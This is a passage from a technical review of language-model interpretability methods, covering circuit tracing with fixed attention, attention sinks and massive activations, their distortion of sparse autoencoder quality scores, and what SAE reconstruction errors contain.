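2. They hold the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at the values recorded from the original model on that prompt.

3. At every layer and token position, they add a correction equal to the real MLP output minus the imitated one. These corrections become the error nodes in the graph.

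The corrections are necessary because the transcoder is far from perfect. Ameisen and colleagues also replaced only the MLPs of an 18-layer research model, with attention working normally and no corrections. With their largest transcoder, the modified model's top next word matched the original's on half of the test prompts. They left out prompts where the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident.

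With the corrections, the local replacement model exactly reproduces every activation and output of the original. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the features describe the model's real mechanism. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same approach, explains that the match holds only for the prompt being studied, because each correction is specific to that prompt.

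The recorded constants make the effect of one feature on another linear. Roughly speaking, an attention head at position i produces:

output at i = sum over positions j of A(i, j) · M · x(j) / n(j)

Here x(j) is the residual stream at position j, n(j) is its normalisation divisor, M is the matrix that determines what the head copies, and A(i, j) is the share of position i's attention that goes to position j. In the real model, changing x(j) also changes A and n, often in complicated ways. When A and n are held constant, doubling x(j) doubles its contribution.

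The MLPs would still be nonlinear, but the transcoder provides a way around them. Each active feature adds a fixed vector multiplied by its activation, so its effect on a later feature doesn't have to pass through the MLPs in between. The direct effect of feature s on feature t becomes:

effect = a(s) · w(s→t)

In this formula, a(s) is the activation of s, and w(s→t) adds up all the routes from s to t through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. The total input to t is the sum of these effects from earlier features, token embeddings and error nodes. The only remaining nonlinear step is the threshold that determines whether t becomes active.

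Holding attention fixed lets researchers split a feature's input into separate contributions that add up, but it can give the wrong answer when a feature also affects attention. Suppose a "Sally" feature has an activation of 5, a later head gives its token 90% of the attention, and the rest of the route multiplies the signal by 0.4. The effect is 5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 1.8. If the activation drops to 2.5, the graph predicts an effect of 0.9, with attention still at 90%. But if the head was attending to that token because of the "Sally" feature, its attention might fall to 50%, and the real effect would be 2.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5.

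Ameisen and colleagues checked the replacement model by changing features in it and in the original model, then comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The differences grew over further layers.

### What fixed attention cannot explain

Ameisen and colleagues say that fixing the attention patterns made their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases. For example, one prompt mentions visits to Aunt Sally, and its next sentence breaks off after "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Sally". The graph shows that information about "Sally" moved from the earlier mention to the end of the text, but it omits the interesting part, which is that the model attended to that mention because the name followed "Aunt". Earlier methods could explain this, so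 Ameisen and colleagues describe the result as something of a regression.

The same thing happens when the model has to choose 1776, 1945 or 1865 as the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in front of 1945, but not to anything that identifies 1945 as correct. Further investigation found three features that seem to mark correct answers, and experiments showed that they play a crucial role.

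A token can also look unimportant because its main effect is on attention. When the model had to complete an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had very little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected where the model attended. A reader of the graph might wrongly conclude that the model had barely used the word.

Transcoders, which are used to explain the MLPs, can also mislead. On a prompt about capital cities, transcoders trained separately for each layer showed a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening one another. The cross-layer version moved all the Copenhagen features to the first layer, which made the graph easier to read but hid the interaction. If the original model relies on that interaction, the simpler graph misrepresents the model's mechanism.

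Other evidence suggests that only some transcoder features correspond closely to anything in the MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public transcoders. In late layers, around half of the active features closely matched single neurons. These features reappeared when the researchers retrained the transcoders from different starting points. The other features varied more between training runs and matched the MLP's response to small input changes less well.

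Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked at addition in Llama-3.1-8B, where earlier researchers had identified 28 important neurons in one layer. Zeroing those neurons reduced accuracy from about 94% to 24%. In one transcoder for the same layer, 87 features appeared relevant, and removing them all reduced accuracy to 31%. Removing only the 63 that resembled neurons reduced it to 75%. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, so Shabalin and Piotrowski think they are artefacts of incomplete training. But accuracy fell much further when all 87 were removed than when only the 63 were, so the 24 may matter in combination with the others.

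### Explaining where a head attends

A few months after Ameisen and colleagues published their method, Kamath and colleagues extended it to cover attention patterns. They start from the score that a head calculates for each pair of positions before it turns the scores into percentages:

score = x(q)ᵀ · W · x(k)

The vector x(q) comes from the position that is attending, x(k) comes from the position it might attend to, and W is a fixed matrix for that head. Kamath and colleagues use SAEs to write each vector as a sum of features, plus a constant and an error. Multiplying this out gives one term for every pair of features:

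contribution of a pair = f(i) · g(j) · (u(i)ᵀ · W · v(j))

Here u(i) and v(j) are the directions of the two features, and f(i) and g(j) are their activations. The largest terms show which feature pairs made the head attend to that position. The number of feature pairs grows quickly, since 100 active features at each position give 10,000 feature pairs for every head and every pair of positions.

Kamath and colleagues also need to know which heads carried each effect in the graph. This is difficult when two features are several layers apart, because the information may have passed through a different head at each layer. If each layer has ten heads and information can also bypass them, there are 11 routes through one layer and 161,051 through five. They avoid this problem by using SAE features of the residual stream at every layer, so that each link in the graph crosses only one layer.

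On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the information that determined where these heads attended, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts.

Kamath and colleagues found that, for the multiple-choice question, certain heads attend to options that carry a "correct answer" feature. The heads always do this to some extent, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers confirmed the mechanism by weakening the feature on the right option and adding it to wrong ones.

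Kamath and colleagues also used the method to study why Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. They expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear sign of this. Instead, one group of heads becomes active when the two words fit together and another when they clash. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to help check whether 18 + 5 = 23. The features on "banana" did not clearly explain why the two prompts led to different answers. The prompts differed in which heads passed the information on, which a graph with fixed attention doesn't show.

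The explanation is still incomplete. How much a head attends to one position depends on the scores of all the other positions as well as its own. Kamath and colleagues can calculate these scores, but a person has to search through them to learn why a head did not attend somewhere else. They also set aside the effect of word order, which probably matters when a text mentions several aunts. In the multiple-choice example, they could not fully trace where the "correct answer" features came from because error nodes hid the earlier steps.

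At least in this version, the new method explains attention better but explains the MLPs less well. It uses SAEs instead of transcoders, so it loses one of the old method's main advantages, which is that effects passing through MLPs are linear. Without that linearity, the effects may be hard to interpret or apply only to one prompt. Kamath and colleagues tried two other ways to avoid long chains of heads, but larger errors built up across the layers.

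Another option is to change the model so that there is less attention to explain. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) gave existing models extra training that penalises links between tokens. GPT-2 kept only 0.22% of its attention links, and its prediction loss rose slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits in the retrained models needed up to four times fewer heads. But these circuits describe the retrained models, and the originals may solve the same tasks differently.

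Circuit studies still commonly hold attention fixed. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (April 2026) uses the public tool circuit-tracer and keeps the attention patterns constant. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) does the same for a model that handles images and text. *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) still describes circuit tracing as a method that replaces only the MLPs. Its improved transcoder explains more of the MLPs' work, but improving the transcoder cannot show why an attention head attended to a particular token.

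### Which expert processes a token

Mixture-of-experts models create a similar problem inside the MLP layers. In these models, a router chooses a few small networks, called experts, to process each token, and the layer adds their weighted outputs. Researchers can explain what the chosen experts do without explaining why the router chose them. Each layer of Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B has 128 experts. The router chooses eight of them for each token, and an additional shared expert processes every token.

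In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) trained a separate set of 512 features for each of the 128 experts at one layer of Gemma 4, and used only the sets that belonged to the experts the router had chosen. The features explained 52% of the variance in the experts' outputs. When they kept the same design but scrambled which set went with which expert, the figure fell to 39%. In a transcoder version, which predicts each expert's output from the layer's input, scrambling lowered the figure from 43% to 12%.

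The router's choice therefore contains a lot of information that the features would otherwise have to supply. This may be partly because each expert can write to at most a quarter of the dimensions in the residual stream, but Bistras and Johnson have not measured how much this contributes. They also leave out the shared expert, and have not yet tested whether people can understand the features or whether the model would still work if the features replaced the experts.

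Shabalin and Piotrowski made attribution graphs from individual neurons in Gemma 4 for 23 short prompts. Within a layer, one or two of the chosen experts usually accounted for most of the chosen experts' combined influence. But in most layers, that combined influence was at most about half of the total, and the shared expert had the rest. In the last five of the model's 30 layers, pruning removed every neuron that belonged to a chosen expert, although the model still used eight chosen experts for each token. Shabalin and Piotrowski say that the chosen experts may matter less in some layers, or that there may be a problem with how attribution graphs handle them.

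Other tools examine the router. *MixtureKit* (2025) displays the weight each expert receives for each token, which helps researchers notice when a model relies too heavily on one expert. *RouterInterp* (2026) tries to explain why the router selects each expert. It estimates which SAE features most affect that selection, then uses examples in which those features are active together to write a description in ordinary language.

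Researchers may know what made a router choose an expert without knowing how much the choice mattered. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) studies routers that receive a signal in addition to their usual input. One experiment weakens this signal at a single router and counts how often the router's two chosen experts change. It does not run the rest of the model with the new experts, so it cannot show whether the model's answer would have changed.

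## Why are the first token and other outlier activations dropped?

Large language models often give most of their attention to the first token of a text, even when that token means nothing. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) found that on a typical prompt, almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. The first token also usually has a few massive activations, which are values hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest.

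SAEs learn by minimising squared error, so a handful of tokens with outlier activations can dominate their training. Researchers therefore often drop the first token, and sometimes other outliers, before training an SAE. This solves the problem in some models with little downside, but in others the outliers also occur on ordinary tokens, so dropping the first token changes almost nothing.

### Where massive activations come from

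Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, count an activation as massive if its size is above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median in the same layer. When they ran LLaMA2-7B on a short text, each layer's output contained about 40,000 values, and at most four were massive. The largest was 2,622, and the median was 0.2. The massive activations always occurred in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B they occurred only at the first token, and in Mixtral-8x7B they also occurred at words such as "and" and "of".

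In many models these values appear suddenly. In LLaMA2-7B they first appear at layer 2, then stay nearly constant until layer 30. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces them to one layer, and reports that their direction stays stable afterwards. According to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), an MLP produces them when one channel of its input passes a threshold.

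Attention sinks appear at about the same depth. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that in Llama-2-7B, the overall size of the first token's activations and the attention it receives both jump around layer 2. Sun and colleagues explain how massive activations could lead to attention sinks. After massive activations appear, most attention scores are negative, but the scores for the tokens that have them are slightly positive. The step that turns scores into percentages exaggerates this difference. In a made-up example, if 99 tokens each score −4 and the sink scores 1, the sink gets 60% of the attention.

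*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) explains why so much of GPT-2's attention goes to the first position, which is called an attention sink. GPT-2 adds a learned vector to each token to mark its position. The first MLP turns the vector for position 1 into a few massive activations, and many later heads contain a constant that matches them, so those heads attend to that position. In the middle and later layers, tokens in the second half of a text gave the first position 56% of their attention on average. Replacing the first position's vector with the second's reduced this to 2%, while erasing the first token's embedding left it at 56%. The sink in GPT-2 therefore depends on the position and hardly at all on which token is there. Other models lack at least one of these parts and still have sinks, so the mechanism must differ between architectures.

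### What attention sinks do

One explanation is that sinks let a head do almost nothing. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so they can't all be zero. When no token is relevant, the head can put its weight on a token whose content adds very little. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to BOS. The head copies less content from BOS than from any other token in their example, so by default it leaves the residual stream almost unchanged.

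Sun and colleagues propose something similar, except that the sink adds a useful constant instead of nothing. They gave each attention head an extra learned key and value to supply this constant, and a GPT-2 model trained this way did not develop massive activations. But Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, found that this change does not prevent them in every architecture.

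Barbero and colleagues offer a broader explanation for why models learn sinks. Each attention layer blends information from different positions, and after many layers this can make the tokens' vectors too similar to tell apart. They call this over-mixing and argue that sinks slow it down. To test this, they changed one word of a prompt, for example from "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through Gemma 7B. The change spread to other positions much more when they left out the BOS token.

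If sinks prevent over-mixing, larger models and models trained on longer texts should have more of them. Barbero and colleagues found that 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model give BOS at least 80% of their attention on average, compared with 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion one. They also trained small models on texts of different lengths, keeping the total amount of text the same. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on 128-token texts and much more common in those trained on longer ones.

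The two explanations are compatible, since a head that does nothing also doesn't mix information between tokens. The evidence that sinks form to prevent over-mixing is suggestive but not conclusive. The Llama models differ in depth and number of heads as well as overall size. The Gemma test is also hard to interpret, because removing BOS from a model trained with it can cause other damage. In Barbero and colleagues' training runs, a small model that always had BOS first during training had a prediction loss of 2.69 with BOS and 7.56 without it. A model trained without a fixed BOS did equally well either way, because it used whatever token came first as its sink.

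### Whether the first token carries information

There is a strong argument that BOS carries no information about the text. A token in these models can read only itself and earlier tokens, and BOS comes first, so its activations are the same for every text. In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) point out that later tokens keep reading from BOS even though it holds no information about the prompt.

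However, an activation can be essential even if it is constant. When Sun and colleagues set four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%, and its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 5.5 to infinity. Setting the same four activations to their usual averages caused no noticeable change, so the model works without variation in these values as long as they are present.

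Owen and colleagues repeated the test on a wider range of models. Zeroing the massive activations raised the perplexity of Mistral-7B from 5 to about 26 million, but that of Falcon-2-11B only from 4.9 to 5.3. They found no clear way to predict which models zeroing would damage. Replacing the activations with their averages was again mostly harmless.

The argument about BOS does not extend to every outlier token. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop in a text is also an outlier, but it comes after other words and can attend to them. In a model without a BOS token, the first token is an ordinary word, and its activations depend on which word it is. Sun and colleagues suggest that models store these nearly constant, massive values on full stops and words like "of" because those tokens carry little meaning. That is plausible, but the rest of such a token's activation could still carry information.

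Zhu and colleagues tested whether a model could use information at the BOS position by letting BOS attend to the whole prompt at one layer, without retraining the model. For Qwen3-VL-8B, average accuracy on four benchmarks that combine images and text rose from 77.3% to 78.6%, and later tokens relied less on BOS as a sink. Later layers can evidently make some use of prompt information placed at BOS. The experiment does not show that unmodified models put any there, and they cannot do so when BOS is the first token, because it cannot attend to the tokens after it. Tokens that end a text or mark turns in a chat can attend to the text before them, so researchers need a different reason to exclude those.

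### What SAE training leaves out

Gemma Scope (Lieberum et al.) leaves BOS, end-of-text and padding tokens out of SAE training, and Llama Scope (He et al.) leaves out the begin and end tokens. This may be because SAEs are trained to reduce squared error, which a very large activation can dominate. The largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B has a square of about 6.9 million. If each of the other 4,095 values at that token were 1, five times the median, their squares would add up to only about 4,100. An SAE trained on such tokens could reduce its error far more by reproducing that one value slightly more accurately than by representing an ordinary word well. Gemma Scope also divides all activations by a fixed number so that their average squared size is 1. A few tokens with enormous activations would make that number much larger and shrink all the other activations.

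This reasoning is strongest for BOS. Padding only fills out short texts to a standard length, so ignoring it loses nothing. But an end-of-text token's activation can depend on the whole document before it. Dropping that token may be harmless if the aim is to study ordinary words, but BOS being constant doesn't justify it.

SAE quality scores are not always comparable either. He and colleagues calculate explained variance as one minus the squared error divided by the squared size of the activation, measured from zero. Most definitions measure that size from the average activation instead. Suppose the average squared size is 100, of which 60 comes from a part that every activation shares, and the SAE's squared error is 10. Their formula gives 90% explained, while the usual one gives 75%, because only 40 of the 100 is variance.

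### How one direction can dominate the score

The usual score is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x is an activation, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and x̄ is the average activation. The double bars mean a vector's length. An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVU of 1 means it is no better than always guessing the average.

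*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that this score can be very misleading when outliers are present. Massive activations always occur in the same few dimensions, so they stretch the cloud of activations along one direction. In the middle layers of the models Delisle and Tan studied, the first principal component, which is the direction with the most variance, accounts for between 70% and 99.9% of all the variance.

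Let w be this direction's share of the variance. Any error vector splits into a part along the direction and a part at right angles to it, and the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the whole. The variance splits in the same way, into a share w along the direction and a share 1 − w outside it. The total score is therefore a weighted average:

FVU = w · FVU(along) + (1 − w) · FVU(outside)

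SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, because errors there are so costly in training. In Delisle and Tan's SAEs it accounts for less than 0.3% of the total error. The first term is then close to zero, which leaves:

FVU(outside) ≈ FVU / (1 − w)

The reported fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) understates the error outside the dominant direction by a factor of about 1/(1 − w), where w is that direction's share of the variance. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the dominant direction holds 99.888% of the variance and the FVU is 0.00037. Dividing 0.00037 by the remaining share, 0.00112, gives 0.33, about 890 times the reported figure. The SAE therefore leaves 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained, although it explains 99.96% of the total.

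Delisle and Tan also directly measured the error outside the direction, and the approximation was accurate to within 0.2%. The table shows their results for six of the models.

| Model | Dominant direction's share of variance | Unexplained, all variance | Unexplained, outside the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.4% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.8% | 25.5% |
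| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.9% | 22.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% |

By the usual score, the Qwen SAE is by far the best of the six and the Gemma-2-9B SAE is the worst, but outside the dominant direction the Qwen SAE is the worst. A reader who saw only the usual score would have no reason to ask what the unexplained third consists of.

The problem also varies by layer. In Pythia-160M, the leading direction accounts for 5% of the variance in the embeddings, 59% after layer 2 and 93% after layer 3. In the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, it accounts for only 11%. The problem can therefore affect a study of a middle layer much more than a study of the embeddings or, in Pythia-1.4B, the final layer.

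### Important features that change between training runs

Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on ten models: GPT-2, four sizes of Pythia, two of Llama 3.1, two of Gemma 2, and Qwen-2.5-7B. They trained each SAE on a middle layer's activations from 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, with up to 64 features per token. They included the BOS token wherever the model adds one. They trained most SAEs five times from different random starting points, and counted a feature as recurring if another run had one with a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7).

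They then ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set each one to zero. In seven of the ten models, the top-ranked features recurred across runs less often than features in general. In the five worst cases, 43 to 48 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with an expected 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random. The two Gemma models, where the dominant direction is weakest, did not have this problem.

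The reason is that an SAE can represent one direction in many ways. Suppose an activation has length 600 along the dominant direction. One feature pointing exactly that way could represent it with an activation of 600. Two tilted features could also represent it if each has an activation of 500 and points 0.6 along the direction and 0.8 sideways, in opposite sideways directions. They contribute 300 + 300 = 600 along the direction, and their sideways parts, 400 and −400, cancel. Another training run could tilt its features in a different sideways direction and reconstruct the activation equally well.

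This also makes the tilted features look important. If a researcher sets one of the two to zero, the other's sideways 400 no longer cancels, and the model receives a large false signal in a direction unrelated to the original activation. Delisle and Tan checked this by removing only the sideways part of each top feature. In four of the models, this did 88–100% as much harm as removing the whole feature. A feature's high ranking may therefore reflect how the SAE split up one direction more than how the model works.

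The instability depends partly on how researchers measure importance. Delisle and Tan also tried replacing a feature's active values with other values it often takes, instead of with zero. In GPT-2, 83% of the top 50 then recurred, compared with 5.5% when they used zero. In Pythia-1.4B, the figure was only 27.5%.

Only about 1% of features are tilted this way, but researchers often study the features at the top of the ranking. Delisle and Tan cite earlier work that used such rankings to choose features when tracing circuits and to find irrelevant features that a classifier relied on.

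### Removing the direction before training

Delisle and Tan's remedy is to take the dominant direction out before the SAE sees the activations. If v is a vector of length 1 in that direction, they subtract the average activation from x and then remove the part along v:

input to the SAE = (x − x̄) − (vᵀ(x − x̄)) v

The SAE learns to reconstruct what remains. When the researchers insert its output into the language model, they also restore the removed part, so the model keeps the signal it needs for its attention sinks.

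In the models with unstable top features, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside the dominant direction fell by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, from 33% to 22% of the variance there, but by only 0.8–4.9% in the other models. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the damage from running the model on SAE reconstructions also fell by 44%. The gain probably comes from freeing up features. On tokens with massive activations, ordinary SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B use 64 features, about 63 of which point partly along the dominant direction.

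Researchers who already have an SAE can get much of the benefit without retraining it. Delisle and Tan excluded every feature noticeably aligned with the direction (0.7–3.9% of the total) and ranked the rest. Between 77.5% and 96% of the new top 50 recurred. Excluding features doesn't improve the reconstruction, because the SAE is unchanged.

A different training objective can also prevent the problem. In the example above, the two tilted features need a total activation of 1,000, while the aligned feature needs only 600. Penalizing the total size of activations, as some older SAE designs do, therefore favors the aligned feature. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty for GPT-2, recurrence among the top 50 rose from 6% to 95%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%.

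Better rankings did not always produce more useful features. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model between "is" and "are" by editing five features chosen from the top 50. With ordinary SAEs, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. After they removed the direction, it worked 7%, 38% and 2% of the time, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, it worked about 64% of the time either way. Removing the direction also made language models' descriptions of the top features more accurate for five models, but less accurate for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Even with the direction removed, only 44–68% of features recurred across whole dictionaries.

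The method also leaves the dominant direction unexplained, since that part of the activation bypasses the SAE and returns to the model. Delisle and Tan found little information in it about the meaning of a text. A classifier given only that part averaged 38–40% accuracy across four sentiment, emotion and topic tasks, roughly what guessing would give. Removing it from the full activation changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. However, these tasks cover only a few kinds of information.

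The direction still strongly affects the models' predictions. When Delisle and Tan replaced its value at every token with the overall average, the prediction loss of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 2.6 to 4.6, and that of Qwen-2.5-7B from 2.6 to 8.4. Using the average for each position instead restored Llama's original loss, so in Llama the signal seems to depend only on whether a token comes first. Qwen's loss was still 4.4, so its signal must also depend on something that varies between texts, probably which later tokens have massive activations.

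### When dropping the first token is enough

This difference between Llama and Qwen determines how well the usual rule works. Delisle and Tan recalculated the dominant direction's share of the variance after dropping the first position, and again after dropping any remaining special tokens.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Without special tokens either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 3% | 3% |
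| Llama-3.1-8B, no BOS added | 98% | 91% | 91% |
| GPT-2 | 97% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77% | 67% | 15% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

The rule used for Llama Scope, which excludes BOS and end-of-text tokens, works very well for Llama-3.1-8B with its normal BOS token. It reduces the factor by which the usual score understates the error, 1/(1 − w), from about 29 to 1.03. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the factor falls only from about 770 to about 310, which still makes the score almost meaningless. Because the problem comes from the size of the activations, excluding tokens by name works only where the largest activations happen to occur at those tokens.

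A model can also move from one group to the other. If a researcher runs Llama-3.1-8B without BOS, dropping the first position leaves the share at 91%. If someone applied an SAE trained under the usual rule to text without BOS, its inputs would probably include outliers that were absent from its training data.

Publicly released SAEs mostly fit this pattern. Delisle and Tan compared the error outside the dominant direction with the total error. The two differed by only 2–5% for a typical Gemma Scope or Llama Scope SAE, but by 56% for one layer of Gemma-2-9B. In Gemma Scope 2, which also excludes special tokens, the error outside the direction was typically about twice the total.

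*Qwen-Scope* instead filters out activations by size, which suits Qwen models better. It does not specify the cutoff, so Delisle and Tan tried 5, 10 and 20 times the median size. In the early and middle layers they tested, each cutoff removed about 0.8% of the tokens. With those tokens removed, the error outside the direction was about 3% larger than the total error. It was 92 to 220 times larger when they kept every token.

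Filtering by size can make an SAE worse at reconstructing the full set of tokens, though. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs for four models without the largest activations, then used them to reconstruct every token. GPT-2's prediction loss rose to 5.3, compared with 4.1 for an SAE trained on all tokens, and Gemma-2-2B's rose to 3.8, compared with 3.0. On the tokens that remained after filtering, the GPT-2 and Gemma SAEs were slightly more accurate than ordinary ones. The Qwen-2.5-7B SAE was less accurate even on those tokens, leaving 34% of the variance outside the direction unexplained, compared with 28% for an ordinary SAE.

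Researchers who insert a filtered SAE into a model therefore need to keep the original activations at the filtered tokens. Those tokens may be fewer than 1% of the text, but attention can still carry information from them to other tokens at every later layer, and the SAE explains none of what they contribute.

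## What is in the part a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct?

An SAE fails to reconstruct part of almost every activation, even on ordinary tokens. For example, the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained left 12–33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The missing part is the error term, which researchers sometimes call "dark matter".

Current evidence suggests that the part a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails to reconstruct is a mixture of noise and things the model uses. Some of it consists of ordinary features that a larger or more specialised SAE would pick up. Another part hardly shrinks as SAEs grow, and it is still unclear how much of that part comes from the model and how much the SAE creates.

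### What the error could contain

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, model the error as a sum of three parts:

error = features the SAE has not learned + dense part + mistakes on features it has learned

The dense part is anything in the activation that is not a sum of a few directions. It could be random noise or a feature that follows a curve instead of a straight line. The mistakes arise when the SAE gives a feature a slightly wrong direction or strength.

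An SAE can lack a feature because its dictionary is too small, but also because the feature isn't worth including. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studies the training objective of older SAEs, which charges for every unit of feature activation:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + 2λ · (sum of the feature activations)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. Suppose λ is 2 and an activation contains a feature with a strength of 1.5. Leaving the feature out gives a loss of 1.5² = 2.25. Representing it with an activation of z gives a loss of (1.5 − z)² + 4z, which is more than 2.25 for any z above zero, so the loss is lowest when the SAE leaves the feature out. For a feature with a strength of 5, the loss is lowest when z is 3. It is then 4 + 12 = 16, compared with 20 for representing the feature exactly and 25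 for leaving it out. The other 2 units of the feature's strength go into the error, an effect known as shrinkage.

Many newer SAEs limit the number of active features instead of penalizing their size. This removes the cause of shrinkage, but the SAE may still leave out a weak feature. Rare features are at a further disadvantage because training averages the loss over many tokens. Missing a feature that appears on one token in a million adds a thousandth as much to the average loss as missing an equally strong one that appears on one in a thousand.

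### Features that other SAEs find

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested directly for missing features. Their method, SAE stitching, adds single features from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. For example, if an activation contains 4 units of "French text" and the smaller SAE supplies all 4, adding a similar feature at 3 units brings the total to 7 and increases the error.

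They used eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and two Gemma Scope SAEs, with 16,384 and 32,768. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they sorted the features by similarity. In GPT-2, they treated a feature as new if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. Adding these new features tended to reduce the error. Starting from the 768-feature SAE, they added the new features from the next larger SAE, then replaced the old features with the larger SAE's versions of them. They repeated this until they reached 12,288 features. On average, both steps reduced the error.

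Part of a small SAE's error is therefore information for which it has no feature. But larger SAEs also use many of their extra features for finer or combined versions of what smaller ones already represent. Three colours and three shapes need only six features, but an SAE with room for nine can learn one for each combination, such as "blue square". It then needs one active feature per input instead of two. Leask and colleagues found a feature for Einstein that breaks down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. Doubling the number of features may therefore capture far less of the missing information than one would expect.

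The training data also affects what an SAE misses. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs on layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models, using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs of the same size. They had features for infectious mononucleosis and the hair cells of the ear, while the Gemma Scope features that responded to the medical text included ones for "often" and "get". Some of the improvement may come from the uniform layout of the medical data, which leaves less for an SAE to learn. Such a specialised SAE would probably do worse on other kinds of text.

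O'Neill and colleagues cite two examples from earlier work of features that general SAEs lacked. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. SAEs trained on pretraining-style text had no features for refusing a request, while SAEs trained on chats did.

Nobody has a full list of a real model's features, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. The most common features appeared in about 1 sample in 16, and the rarest in about 1 in 300,000. Four types of SAE, each with 3,200 features, explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

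This result fits the idea that rare features end up in the error. It doesn't measure how much of the error they make up, because an SAE can partly reconstruct a missing feature by combining others. Rarity also can't be the only reason SAEs miss features, since a TopK variant called BatchTopK found just 3 of 3,200 features when all were equally common, while TopK found 99.9% of them.

A small reconstruction error is also weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting points. These SAEs still explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary SAEs.

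### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues asked how much of the error a simple formula could predict from the activation itself. For each SAE, they looked for the matrix B and constant c that made Bx + c as close as possible to the error. They call this prediction the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error:

error = (Bx + c) + nonlinear error

If the SAE lacks a feature that has its own direction, a matrix can compute that feature's strength from the activation x. Suppose x has two coordinates and the SAE reconstructs only the first. The error then equals the second coordinate, and a matrix that copies this coordinate predicts the error perfectly. Errors that depend on which features the SAE switched on are much harder for a matrix to predict, because which features switch on is not a linear function of x.

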